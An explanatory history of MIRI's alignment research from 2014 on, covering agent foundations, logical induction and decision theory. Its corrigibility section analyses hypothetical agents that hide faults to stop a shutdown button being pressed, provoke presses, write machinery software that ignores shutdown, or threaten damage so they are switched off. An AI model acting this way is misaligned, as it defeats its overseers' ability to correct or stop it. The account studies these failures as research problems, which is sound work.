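# How MIRI judged and gave up its own alignment research programmes, 2014 to 2020

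## MIRI in 2014 and its case for theoretical research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. From 2014 to 2020 its staff worked mainly on how to make an artificial intelligence pursue the goals its developers intend, even when it matches or exceeds people at reasoning across most domains. Researchers call this the alignment problem, and they call such a system artificial general intelligence (AGI). MIRI had three programmes on the problem. The first, from 2014, covered the mathematical theory of idealised reasoners. The second, from 2016, covered machine learning. The third, from 2017, was a set of research lines that MIRI mostly kept unpublished.

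### From outreach to mathematics

For its first four years the organisation consisted of Yudkowsky alone. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, a self-assessment by Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, it grew from 2004, and by 2006 most of its effort went into outreach. This included a long series of essays by Yudkowsky and an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. The organisation was called the Singularity Institute until February 2013, according to MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page.

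According to the outreach instalment of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, MIRI began withdrawing from public work in mid-2012, when Singularity University, a separate organisation, offered to take over the Summit. The deal closed that December. A new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, took over MIRI's training courses in reasoning. That left research, and in April 2013 MIRI announced that its research would be mathematical (MIRI, 2013).

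Part of MIRI's reasoning was that institutes at Oxford and Cambridge had begun to warn the public about AI, with a university prestige that MIRI could not match. MIRI also thought money would achieve more in mathematical research, because few people could do useful work on AI strategy or the philosophy of machine values, and academics who did not share MIRI's assumptions tended to ignore such work. A mathematician, on the other hand, can take up a clearly stated problem without holding any view about AI. MIRI's example was a draft result on its blog, which Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, read and commented on within hours. That is decent evidence that mathematicians would look at the work, but not that the work would help anyone build a safe machine.

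MIRI sorted its open problems by how well anyone could state them. It classed the extrapolation of human values as a philosophy problem, because nobody could yet say precisely what that would mean. The question of how a self-modifying program can trust its own successor was already a problem in mathematical logic. MIRI hoped to turn all the philosophy problems into maths problems eventually, and cited precedents such as Claude Shannon's theory of information and Andrey Kolmogorov's work on complexity. MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014) added a further stage, from mathematics into engineering.

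MIRI did this research through small workshops. In November 2012, four researchers had met for a week and developed a new probabilistic logic, which offered a partial way around Alfred Tarski's theorem on the impossibility of defining truth within a formal system. MIRI held five workshops in 2013, attended by 35 researchers. Fifteen had doctorates, and three were assistant professors or above. The typical workshop was cheap, with a budget of about $5,000, and MIRI also used it to assess potential hires.

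### Staff and money

At the end of 2013 MIRI had five full-time employees, and only one of them, Yudkowsky, was a researcher. In April 2014 it hired two people from its workshops, Benya Fallenstein and Nate Soares. Soares had prepared for his workshop by working through several textbooks on MIRI's online reading list. Patrick LaVictoire joined in March 2015, which brought the research staff to four. According to *MIRI's 2015 winter fundraiser*, Muehlhauser left that June and Soares replaced him as executive director. The ideas of Soares, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky shaped most of what follows.

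Donors paid for nearly all of it. MIRI took in about $1.66 million, including gifts in kind, in the twelve months to the end of February 2014, according to figures in the fundraising instalment of its *2013 in Review* (2014). The entrepreneur Jed McCaleb gave $525,000 in a single gift of cryptocurrency, and the investor Peter Thiel gave $250,000. Grantmaking bodies gave nothing. MIRI set a target of $1.7 million for the following year but fell well short. Its *2014 review* (2015) put contributions for the calendar year at $1,237,557. Muehlhauser explained that he had chosen to spend the time on recruiting rather than fundraising.

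He was confident about the research itself. In MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) he wrote that MIRI had "tested and validated" its new focus and that it was time to grow. His reasons were that the workshops had produced results on many fronts, with no sign that the supply was running out, and that AI researchers had started asking what a technical agenda on the subject would look like. But steady results show only that researchers can make progress on a set of problems, not that the problems are the right ones, and it is hard to see what MIRI could have observed in 2014 that would have settled that question.

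### What the alignment problem is

In a public question-and-answer session in June 2015, his second week as director, Soares said that even with unlimited computing power he would not know how to write a program that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The example deliberately leaves out human values. Nobody disputes what diamond is, and speed is no obstacle, but nobody has a method for making a general reasoner reliably pursue even this goal. Making it pursue something subtler, such as human welfare, would require such a method and also a much harder specification of the goal.

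MIRI later explained the danger by comparing AI training to evolution. Evolution selected the ancestors of humans only for passing on their genes, but it produced brains with goals of their own, such as eating ice cream, which matched that criterion only roughly. The mismatch grew once people were clever enough to invent birth control. Modern AI developers train a neural network by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to reduce the network's error. MIRI argued in November 2018 that a highly capable system trained this way could end up with internal targets quite different from those its developers trained it towards, in which case an AGI would competently pursue something nobody wanted.

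### Why theory first

One participant in the 2015 session asked how MIRI, with no AGI to experiment on, could raise the odds that its work would matter to the people who eventually built one. In reply, Soares imagined asking Kolmogorov, while he was formalizing probability theory, how he planned to raise the chance that his theory would be useful. Soares said Kolmogorov might fairly have answered that he was still trying to work out what "chance" meant.

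Soares gave a more practical argument to Wei Dai, who had worked on decision theory alongside MIRI's researchers for years. Dai pointed out that mainstream AI might succeed by trial and error, making MIRI's theory irrelevant, or that the theory might help somebody else build a dangerous system sooner. Soares agreed that much of this danger was real. He thought a good formal account of reasoning under logical uncertainty (how sure to be of mathematical claims that one has not yet proved) would quite likely bring AGI closer. He would still rather have ten years and systems built on a decade of formal understanding than twenty years with 19 spent on hacks and one on patches. Without such work, he expected the default outcome to be bad almost regardless, so he thought the research would bring some bad outcomes sooner but also make some good ones possible.

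This is a coherent bet, but it assumes that the understanding would carry over to whatever machines people actually built, which Dai's question had already put in doubt. If AGI came from methods the theory did not apply to, the ten years would not help.

MIRI's best-known statement of the case is an analogy with space flight. *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, a post from MIRI's 2015 winter fundraiser, describes a world that developed aircraft before calculus or celestial mechanics and now wants to send people to the Moon. Yudkowsky turned the idea into a dialogue, *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, which MIRI published in October 2018. In it, Alfonso, a sensible sceptic, assumes that one points the craft at the Moon and lets the pilot correct the course on the way. Beth, who works for a "Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute", tells him that nobody can yet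 plot any path that ends at the Moon, and that the right path may not involve pointing at the Moon.

Researchers at Beth's institute want to know how to fire an ideal cannonball, on a perfectly round Earth without air, so that it circles the planet for ever. Newton's mechanics gives a short answer. The ball stays up when gravity supplies exactly the pull that a circular path requires, which means v²/r = g, where v is the ball's speed, r the Earth's radius and g the acceleration due to gravity. The speed is about 7.9 kilometres a second. Alfonso objects that no one will ever ride to the Moon in a cannonball. Beth agrees, but argues that people who could land a rocket on the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so a civilisation that cannot solve it should not attempt a launch.

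Several details are jokes about MIRI's agenda. The cannonball puzzle is called "tiling positions", after the "tiling agents" problem of how a system can trust its successors, and a side project on adding ever smaller vectors is the beginning of calculus. Alfonso also suspects that Beth wants mathematical certainty in a field where there is none. She denies it and says the purpose is to raise the chance of success from roughly zero, which a proof about a vacuum might do if steering jets handled whatever it left out.

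The dialogue explains MIRI's position well, but as an argument it relies a good deal on hindsight, since every reader knows that the cannonball question did lead to the Moon. Beth concedes that nobody can tell in advance which questions will matter. In 2018 nobody knew whether MIRI's puzzles about idealised agents would prove as useful as the cannonball question or were merely puzzles that a few clever people enjoyed. The story also gives doubters no reason to think that AI is where rocketry was before Newton.

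### Deconfusion

Such research, if it works, helps people think more clearly. In its November 2018 update, signed by Soares, MIRI called this "deconfusion", which meant making people able to think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. At ten he was puzzled that eight plus infinity should still be infinity, because subtracting infinity from both sides of ∞ + 8 = ∞ seems to leave 8 = 0. He wrote that the best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused.

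Georg Cantor's work in the nineteenth century resolved the puzzle. He treated two collections as the same size if their members can be paired off with none left over. If eight new objects are added to the counting numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, the new objects can be paired with the numbers 0 to 7 and each old number n with n + 8, so the enlarged collection is no bigger than before. Taking infinitely many numbers away from the counting numbers can leave none, eight (if everything from 8 upwards is removed) or infinitely many (if the even numbers are removed), so "infinity minus infinity" has no single answer and the step to 8 = 0 fails. Soares's point was that he understood this at twenty without being as good a mathematician as Cantor, because other people can easily learn a result once somebody has cleared up the confusion.

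Soares thought that words like "optimisation" and "aiming", as AI researchers used them, were as poorly understood as infinity was before Cantor, and said that even he had to take care to avoid nonsense when explaining them. In 2014 MIRI had described a path from philosophy through mathematics to engineering. By 2018 it was telling readers that its solutions were meant to give future developers a clear view of the problem, and not to expect them to show directly how to build an aligned AGI. Soares was excited about logical induction, MIRI's 2016 method for assigning sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, less because of the algorithm itself than because nobody could have written down any such method a few years earlier.

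### Why success was hard to see

MIRI's directors knew early on that they had trouble measuring progress. In the operations instalment of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser admitted that he had found no numbers that tracked what MIRI cared about, which he blamed partly on his having set no deadlines for the task. Two years later Soares listed the measures he used. Most of them counted activity: papers, forum posts, conferences, workshop participants, and people outside MIRI who had produced a technical result. The most important measure was progress on the core problems, which he called "a very fuzzy metric".

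Mostly insiders judged MIRI's progress. Muehlhauser estimated that MIRI released about as much research on its core subject in 2013 as it had from 2000 to 2012. He added that, counting unpublished work, Yudkowsky alone had made much more progress in those earlier years than MIRI and its workshops made in 2013. Outsiders could check the first claim by reading the papers, but they could not check the second. By 2018 MIRI had an explicit policy of keeping most new results internal, and it acknowledged that even its staff had to judge progress mostly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from working demonstrations. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, wrote that without the concept of deconfusion MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane".

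Some of this could still be checked, since a theorem is either proved or not. Soares also set a target for the five years from 2015 of producing a full theoretical account of how to build an aligned AGI by brute force, given absurd amounts of computing power. His starting point was AIXI, the researcher Marcus Hutter's equation for an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI works only under assumptions that fail in the real world, and MIRI wanted a version without them. Soares presented the target as a hope rather than a forecast, but people outside MIRI could recognise if anyone reached it. However, no theorem could show that the confusion it removed had been an obstacle to safe AI.

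### The three programmes

MIRI's research changed as it grew. In 2013 it was looking for mathematicians to join one researcher. By its *MIRI 2017 fundraiser and strategy update*, it wanted about ten more research staff within two years, most of them software engineers. The three programmes overlapped and ended in quite different ways.

| Programme | Announced | Main people | Stated aim | How it ended |
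|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 2014 | Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky | Work out the mathematics of idealised reasoners and decision-makers | MIRI continued it beside newer work |
| Machine learning agenda ("Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems") | 2016 | Jessica Taylor, LaVictoire | Find ways to align advanced systems that resemble present-day machine learning | It lapsed when its researchers left |
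| The 2017 directions | 2017, with more detail in 2018 | Fallenstein, Yudkowsky, Soares | Find new foundations for optimisation, transparent and easier to align than gradient descent | In December 2020 MIRI announced that they had largely failed |

Two questions about each programme are what its researchers hoped to get from it and why they or outside reviewers came to see it as inadequate. It also matters whether Yudkowsky and Soares held MIRI's own work to the standard they applied to other people's alignment proposals, a great many of which they have rejected, often in severe terms.

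## The agent foundations agenda: aims and results, 2014 to 2018

MIRI's first research agenda turned its general case for theory into a list of problems. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, identified three challenges in building an aligned system that is smarter than people. Developers would have to make an agent that reliably pursues the goals they give it, and they would have to specify good goals formally. Because their early attempts would contain mistakes, they would also need the agent to help them correct those mistakes.

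Soares and Fallenstein thought testing could not give enough confidence in a highly capable AI system. They cited a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its own board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A search inside a simulation would have missed this trick if the simulation included only the parts that seemed relevant. A far more capable system could surprise its makers in far more ways, so Soares and Fallenstein also wanted a formal understanding, consisting of a precise statement of the problem the system should solve and an account of why the actual system solves it. The account had to wait until somebody could build such a system, but they thought work on the problem statement could begin at once.

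MIRI's researchers explained their aim by comparing it with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because no move follows necessarily from the position, as each step does in algebra. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves and replies. The tree is far too large for anyone to build this player, but the description shows what a practical chess program approximates. The comparison makes the aim clear, but it also makes the project's prospects look better than they were. Shannon started from a game with fixed rules and an agreed definition of winning, and nobody had either for an agent acting in the real world.

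### Choosing the problems

Soares and Fallenstein limited the agenda to problems that met four conditions, including being tractable, uncrowded and focused. A tractable problem was concrete enough for researchers to make progress on it immediately. They considered program verification, the mathematical checking of software, crucial for reliable systems, but left it out because a lively community was already working on it. Solving a focused problem would help people build aligned systems in particular, not just more intelligent ones.

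The last condition ruled out work that people could safely hand over to the early AI systems that would precede a superintelligence. Computer vision was one example, because an automated engineer with poor vision could still make real contributions to it, and almost any agent would have reason to improve its own vision. But if an agent had a motive to deceive its programmers, they could not trust it to research how to remove that motive.

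Several of their problems fit the condition of focus badly. They admitted that decision theory and logical uncertainty could strike people as general AI research, since an ideal theory of decisions might help anyone build a capable machine. They replied that developers might reach superintelligence without such a theory, using heuristics that nobody understood, but that nobody was likely to be able to align the result. This explains why they expected theory to help safety more than capabilities, but not how anyone would apply the theory to such heuristics. Dai had raised a similar doubt in 2015.

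### The six areas

Four of the areas concern the design of a reliable agent. One of these, realistic world-models, is the problem of how an agent should learn about a world that contains it. The best existing theory, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, describes a predictor that receives one bit at a time, considers every computer program that might be producing the bits, and favours the simpler ones. Hutter's AIXI extends this theory to include actions. In both cases the agent is outside the world and exchanges signals with it, whereas a real computer is part of the world it has to model.

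Soares and Fallenstein described a further difficulty with goals, which they called ontology identification. Suppose an agent's goal is to make diamond, which its programmers have defined as a certain arrangement of carbon atoms. If the agent comes to model the world with quantum physics, its model may no longer contain atoms as basic objects, and the agent needs some way to find the diamonds in the new model. Rewarding the agent for what it observes would not help, because it could then do best by taking control of its sensors.

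Decision theory studies what makes an action the best one available. The obvious method is to work out what would happen after each possible action and choose the one with the best result. But a computer program is deterministic, so it will take only one of the actions, and it is unclear what "would happen" if it took another. Soares and Fallenstein illustrated this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If a program plays against an exact copy of itself, the copies must make the same move. Standard causal reasoning holds the opponent's move fixed and so recommends defection, which leaves both copies worse off than if both had cooperated.

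Logical uncertainty is the uncertainty of a reasoner who has all the relevant facts but has not worked out what follows from them. For example, someone may know exactly how a complicated machine works but still be unable to tell which of two chutes it will drop a ball into. Standard probability theory does not allow for this kind of uncertainty, because it assumes that reasoners know every logical consequence of what they believe.

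The last of the four areas, Vingean reflection, is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is to predict anything smarter than oneself. It is the study of how an agent can trust a successor whose actions it cannot calculate in advance. Engineers might check a military drone's program to verify that it obeys its rules of engagement. They could not verify an AI serving as a general this way, because its value would lie in strategies that nobody had foreseen.

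Research on error-tolerant design covers agents that let people correct them. It includes giving an agent an incentive to have little impact, which is harder to define than it seems. For example, a system cannot follow an order not to affect the physical world, because its own memory chips are part of that world.

Value specification is the problem of getting a machine to learn what people want, since nobody can write it all down. If programmers label many scenes of happy people as good and many scenes of suffering as bad, the simplest rule that fits the labels may be that human-shaped things acting happy are good. A system following that rule might build crowds of smiling puppets. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a system that would notice when its examples left a question undecided and ask about it.

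MIRI's web page of the same title presents the agenda with a supporting paper for each area and an annotated bibliography. Some areas were better defined than others from the start. Work on logical uncertainty already went back decades, and there was a fairly clear idea of what an answer would look like. The agenda describes deciding what to do when uncertain about morality, a question within value specification, as a "philosophical problem".

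### Logical induction

The programme's most substantial result came in logical uncertainty. The difficulty is that, under the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then every true statement logically implies that it is, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfect reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never computed the digit. Mathematicians do not reason like this, and neither would any machine with limited time.

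In *Logical Induction* (2016), the MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors replaced the requirement of perfect consistency with a condition about betting. Every mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for a sentence is the price at which it will buy or sell that share on a given day. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover adds sentences to a list of proved results. Traders bet against the reasoner, and each trader is a program that produces a trading plan every day. The traders must be "efficiently computable", which means that a trader's running time on day n may grow no faster than some fixed power of n.

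The value of a trader's shares can depend on sentences that have not yet been proved or disproved. The trader's cash and shares therefore have a range of possible values each day, one for each way of marking sentences true or false that fits the results proved so far. A trader exploits the reasoner if these values, taken over all days, have a lower limit but no upper limit, meaning the trader can make unlimited gains while risking only a limited loss. A reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

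A reasoner that always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents fails, because a trader can buy one share a day. If the theorem prover takes 20 days to prove the sentence, the trader is never down by more than $10 and then gains 50 cents a day forever.

A trader can profit from bets on distant digits of π without knowing any of the answers. The claim that some very remote digit is a 7 is already true or false, but nobody can compute it in the time available. About one digit in ten seems to be a 7. Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing such claims at 15 cents. A trader can sell one share in each, taking in $1.50 and paying out about $1 for every ten claims. If it stakes only a small part of its budget and waits for old bets to settle before placing many new ones, it can never lose more than the budget, while its winnings grow without limit. If the price is 5 cents, the trader buys instead, paying 50 cents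 for ten shares that will return about $1. Only a price of 10 cents leaves no profit in betting on the frequency, so the prices must approach 10 cents. If an efficient program could predict the digits better than this, a trader could use its predictions, and the prices would have to follow them.

The digits have to be very remote, because a trader could calculate nearer ones. A computer can find the nth digit of π in a time that grows only as a power of n. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore used the Ackermann function to choose the positions. It grows so fast that by the fourth claim in their series, the position is a number with more digits than the observable universe has atoms.

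Similar arguments show that a logical inductor, meaning any reasoner that meets the criterion, has many other good properties. Its prices must converge, since a trader could profit forever by buying low and selling high on a price that kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents. It must also learn patterns before anyone proves them. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists and each run takes an enormous time. A logical inductor eventually becomes nearly certain of the nth case by day n, long before the theorem prover could finish the run. Garrabrant and colleagues compared it to the rigorous mathematician G. H. Hardy, who comes to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

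They proved that such a reasoner exists by describing an algorithm. It combines a growing list of traders into one and each day looks for prices at which the combined trader would not trade. This works only if the traders' orders change smoothly as prices change. For example, the sentence "this sentence's price is below 50 cents" is true and worth buying at any price below 50 cents, but false and worth selling at 50 cents or more. If a trader switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, there would be no price at which it did not trade. A trader whose orders change smoothly must pass through a price at which it neither buys nor sells.

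The algorithm is impractical to run, as its inventors acknowledged. It uses resources inefficiently and has no method for choosing which questions to work on. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, and the bounds on how long that takes are poor. The paper also includes a proof that changing the prices on any finite number of days does not break the criterion, so a reasoner could price "1 + 1 = 2" at three cents for its first billion days and still be a logical inductor. A shorter version of the paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), adds that the way the algorithm updates its beliefs is "not very transparent", which is a drawback in work on trustworthy reasoning.

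The result is impressive as mathematics. "Logical Induction" lists twelve properties that researchers had wanted from a reasoner of this kind. The criterion was designed to secure two of them, that the reasoner be computable and hard to exploit, and the other ten followed. Its value for safety is less certain. It describes where good reasoning ends up, but gives an engineer no way to test whether a particular system is reasoning well today. In 2018 MIRI made the modest claim that logical inductors give at least a clue about why people use words like "probably" in mathematics, and that AI systems might need to reason in a similar way.

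### The shutdown problem

The agenda's work on error tolerance defined a problem but did not solve it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defined a corrigible agent as one that tolerates or assists its programmers' efforts to correct it. Such an agent does not deceive its programmers, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and ensures that any new agents it builds are also corrigible. Soares and his co-authors, who included Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University, thought a method's failure to produce corrigible agents was reason enough to give it up.

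An agent with a fixed goal would not behave this way by default. The paper models agents with a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, and assumes that the agent chooses the action with the highest expected number. Whatever its goal is, it will usually achieve more of it by staying switched on and keeping that goal. Adding a penalty for deception only gives it a reason to look for forms of manipulation that the programmers' definition doesn't cover. The paper compares this to installing a refrigerating element in a toaster to stop it burning bread.

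To study a simplified version of the problem, they considered an agent with a shutdown button. They wanted a utility function under which the agent shuts down when the programmers press the button and has no incentive to prevent or cause a press. The agent should also ensure that any agents it builds obey the button, and otherwise do its normal work. The simplest attempt rewards the agent for its work if nobody presses the button, and gives it a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does.

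As an invented example, suppose the agent expects 100 units of utility from its work and there is an even chance that the programmers will press the button. It can leave them alone or interfere, which reduces the value of its work to 95. It could interfere by hiding a fault, which cuts the chance of a press to 10 per cent, or by alarming the programmers, which raises the chance to 90 per cent. If the agent receives 20 units for shutting down, leaving the programmers alone is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60 and hiding the fault is worth 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 20 = 87.5, so the agent would hide the fault.

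| What the agent does | Payment of 20 | Payment of 100 | Payment of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the programmers alone | 60 | 100 | 125 |
| Hides a fault to prevent a press | 87.5 | 95.5 | 100.5 |
| Alarms them to cause a press | 27.5 | 99.5 | 144.5 |

If the payment is too low, the agent prevents a press, and if it is too high, the agent provokes one, perhaps by doing something harmful. It does neither only if the payment is close to what it expects from its work. In this example the safe range is 88.75 to 101.25. If interfering lowers the agent's payoff by 1 unit instead of 5, the range shrinks to 97.75 to 100.25. Soares and colleagues proved that there is always a payment low enough to make preventing a press worthwhile and another high enough to make provoking one worthwhile.

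No programmer could keep a fixed reward for shutting down inside so narrow a range, because the value that an agent expects from its work changes all the time. An agent that wins a lottery, for example, has more to lose from shutting down. Armstrong's proposal, called utility indifference, adjusts the reward automatically. In the paper's version, the programmers write a separate utility function that rewards proper shutdown, and add a correction to it. The correction equals the utility that the agent expects if nobody presses the button, minus the shutdown utility that it expects if somebody does. Pressing and not pressing then always have the same expected value, so the agent has no incentive to make a press more or less likely. It also shuts down when the programmers press the button.

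However, the agent has no reason to preserve the button. Suppose it has to write software for heavy machinery on a building site. Software that ignores the shutdown signal is worth 100 to the agent, while software that obeys it takes slightly longer to write and is worth 99. To discourage the dangerous version, the programmers have set its shutdown utility at −1,000, and that of the safe version at 0. But the correction for the dangerous software is 100 − (−1,000) = 1,100, so the agent still gets 100 if somebody presses the button. It would get only 99 with the safe software, so it chooses the dangerous software. A larger punishment would only produce a larger correction.

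The agent also behaves as if nobody will ever press the button, which distorts how it weighs chance events. In the paper's example, a coin toss is worth 10 units to the agent if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss has an expected value of 5. But the agent could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, an unpressed button means the coin landed heads, so the agent values this plan at 10 and builds the arm. It has arranged to shut itself down after bad news, as though that could prevent the bad news. An agent that could not reach the button might threaten to do damage after every disappointment so that its programmers would press the button.

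Soares and colleagues thought that a better theory of counterfactuals might solve the problem with the coin, which linked this work to decision theory. They were less hopeful about the agent's failure to preserve the button, because it comes from the same balancing that makes the agent indifferent. They also doubted that anyone could easily define "shut down" for an agent that is halfway through constructing a building. Armstrong's own version does not have the button problem, but it still leads agents to act as if they held false beliefs and to take bad gambles.

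The paper ends with the problem open, and researchers have kept returning to it. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes making shutdown the agent's goal, and argues that the agent's incentive to manipulate people into pressing the button is less serious than the 2015 paper suggested. A workshop paper by Nayebi, presented in January 2026, still started from a restatement of the five requirements. Few of MIRI's other papers from these years stated a safety problem so plainly, but the 2015 paper's results were mostly negative. It showed that two natural designs fail, within a model that its authors expected to look nothing like an eventual theory of corrigibility.

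### Trusting a successor

The obstacle in Vingean reflection comes from a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. It applies to formal systems strong enough to express statements about their own proofs. If such a system can prove the statement "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can also prove P. This is surprising, because one might expect a sound system to be able to prove that statement for every P.

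An agent that acts only after proving, in some formal system, that the action is safe faces a problem when it considers building a smarter successor that follows the same rule. It cannot predict the successor's actions, so it cannot check them one by one. It needs a general argument that the successor will do only what the system proves safe, and that whatever the system proves safe is safe. The second claim has the form "if P is provable, then P is true". By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove this claim only for actions it could already prove safe directly. If it could prove the claim for every action, the system would prove every action safe, including disastrous ones.

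MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described it in 2013 and wanted "tiling" agents, which could approve an endless line of successors like themselves. An agent can get around Löb's theorem by building a successor that reasons in a weaker system than its own, but the successor must then do the same, so each generation can prove less than the one before. Fallenstein and Soares found partial solutions in simplified models. In 2018 Soares reported that he had "stumbled across" a solution to the original tiling problem while working on something else. MIRI promised a paper on it "soon. Or, at least, eventually", but until then outsiders could not check the claim.

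Löb's theorem helps in a different setting. Mihály Bárász, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and others studied programs that play the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's source code. One of these programs cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Suppose two such programs meet, and let P be the statement that both cooperate. If P is provable, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate and P will be true. The programs' formal system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P. The two programs therefore cooperate with each other, although neither would cooperate with a program that defects. The group also wrote working code for such games.

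Logical induction offered another approach to self-trust. Logical inductors learn to trust their later beliefs more than their current ones, and they avoid the usual paradoxes because their beliefs come in degrees. This is weaker than the trust MIRI was looking for, because it applies to the same reasoner after more thought, not to a machine of a new design.

### Functional decision theory

MIRI's main answer to the puzzle of the identical copies was functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in 2017. It grew out of Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory and Dai's updateless decision theory. In this theory, an agent's choice is the output of a mathematical function that other things in the world may also compute. The agent should choose as if it were deciding the function's output everywhere it is computed.

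Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets nothing. An agent playing its exact copy is choosing between 2 and 1, so it cooperates. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein asked what should happen if the opponent makes the same choice only 98 per cent of the time. If the agent's choice carries over to the opponent in those cases, cooperation has an expected payoff of 0.98 × 2 = 1.96, and defection has one of 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 3 = 1.04.

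It is hard to tell when the choice does carry over. An imperfect copy computes a slightly different function, so one has to work out how that function would behave if the agent's own function had a different output. Mathematics fixes the outputs of both, so this means reasoning about a logically impossible situation. Evidential decision theory instead treats the agent's choice simply as evidence about what the opponent will do, but philosophers have long criticised it for recommending that people manage the news, much as the agent did with its coin and its arm. Functional decision theory gives a convincing answer in the clear cases, but in the unclear ones it relies on an account of "logical counterfactuals". The 2014 agenda had listed this as an open problem, and MIRI still counted counterfactuals among the central problems of decision theory in 2018.

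### Embedded agency

By 2018 MIRI had rearranged the six areas. Its *2018 research plans and predictions* uses a classification by Garrabrant, who had taken over Soares's job of forecasting progress. Garrabrant and Abram Demski, another MIRI researcher, gave a full introduction to the classification later that year in *Embedded Agency*.

| Area in 2014 | Heading in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | Embedded world-models |
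| Logical uncertainty | Embedded world-models |
| Decision theory | Decision theory |
| Vingean reflection | Robust delegation |
| Error tolerance | Robust delegation |
| Value specification | Robust delegation, for the most part |
| No equivalent | Subsystem alignment |

Embedded agency is the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. An embedded agent is smaller than the world it has to model, and this problem is called embedded world-models. It has no sharp boundary across which it receives inputs and sends out actions, so the usual definitions of a decision do not apply. It may also have to rely on a more capable agent, such as an improved version of itself, much as people would rely on an AI built to serve them. Corrigibility, value learning and Vingean reflection could therefore all be grouped under robust delegation.

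Subsystem alignment was a new heading. The parts of an agent can work against each other, and in particular an agent may create an internal process that pursues its own goal. The 2014 agenda covered agents that deliberately build other agents, but it had no separate area for agents that do so by accident. MIRI's comparison of AI training with evolution was about this danger, so the new heading brought agent foundations somewhat closer to machine learning.

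Unlike the old list, the restatement explained why these problems belonged together. All of them arise when one drops the assumption, built into Solomonoff's theory and AIXI, that the agent stands outside the world. This made the programme easier to understand but changed its emphasis. In 2014 the three top-level challenges concerned what developers would need to build a safe system. The restatement no longer gave separate headings to error tolerance and value specification, the areas closest to that need and the ones where MIRI had scored its own progress lowest.

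The 2014 agenda did not promise a design for an aligned AGI. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that a theory of reliable decision-making would be useful even if it were too idealised to implement, because it would help people design and judge practical methods. MIRI's warning in 2018 that its solutions would not directly show anyone how to build an aligned AGI was therefore consistent with that agenda. It was a retreat only from the brute-force target that Soares had set in 2015.

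MIRI's aim changed only a little between 2014 and 2018, but its standard for success changed more. In 2014, theory was supposed to supply half of an argument for trusting a particular machine, by stating exactly what problem the machine had to solve. The agenda listed technical problems, so a reader could at least ask whether anyone had solved them. Under the 2018 description, a result succeeded if it left researchers less confused. Logical induction easily met that standard, although nobody could use it. This was a reasonable way to describe early theoretical work, but it made failure harder to recognise.

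## How agent foundations was scored by MIRI and by outside reviewers

MIRI rated its own progress in every area of the agent foundations agenda for each year from 2015 to 2017, and published the ratings next to the progress that Soares had expected. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that had made the risks of advanced AI one of its causes, commissioned outside reviews of MIRI's papers before deciding how much to give it. The work that MIRI rated highest did not impress the reviewers, and the paper they admired most came from an area where MIRI had given itself a middling score.

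### MIRI's ratings

MIRI first published its ratings as words. It added the numbers in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), where 1 means "limited" progress, 2 "weak-to-modest", 3 "modest", 4 "modest-to-strong" and 5 "sizable". MIRI treated logical uncertainty and realistic world-models (which it also called naturalized induction) as one area, so there are five rows for the agenda's six areas.

| Area | 2015 predicted | 2015 rated | 2016 predicted | 2016 rated | 2017 predicted | 2017 rated |
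|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and world-models | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Error tolerance | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Value specification | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

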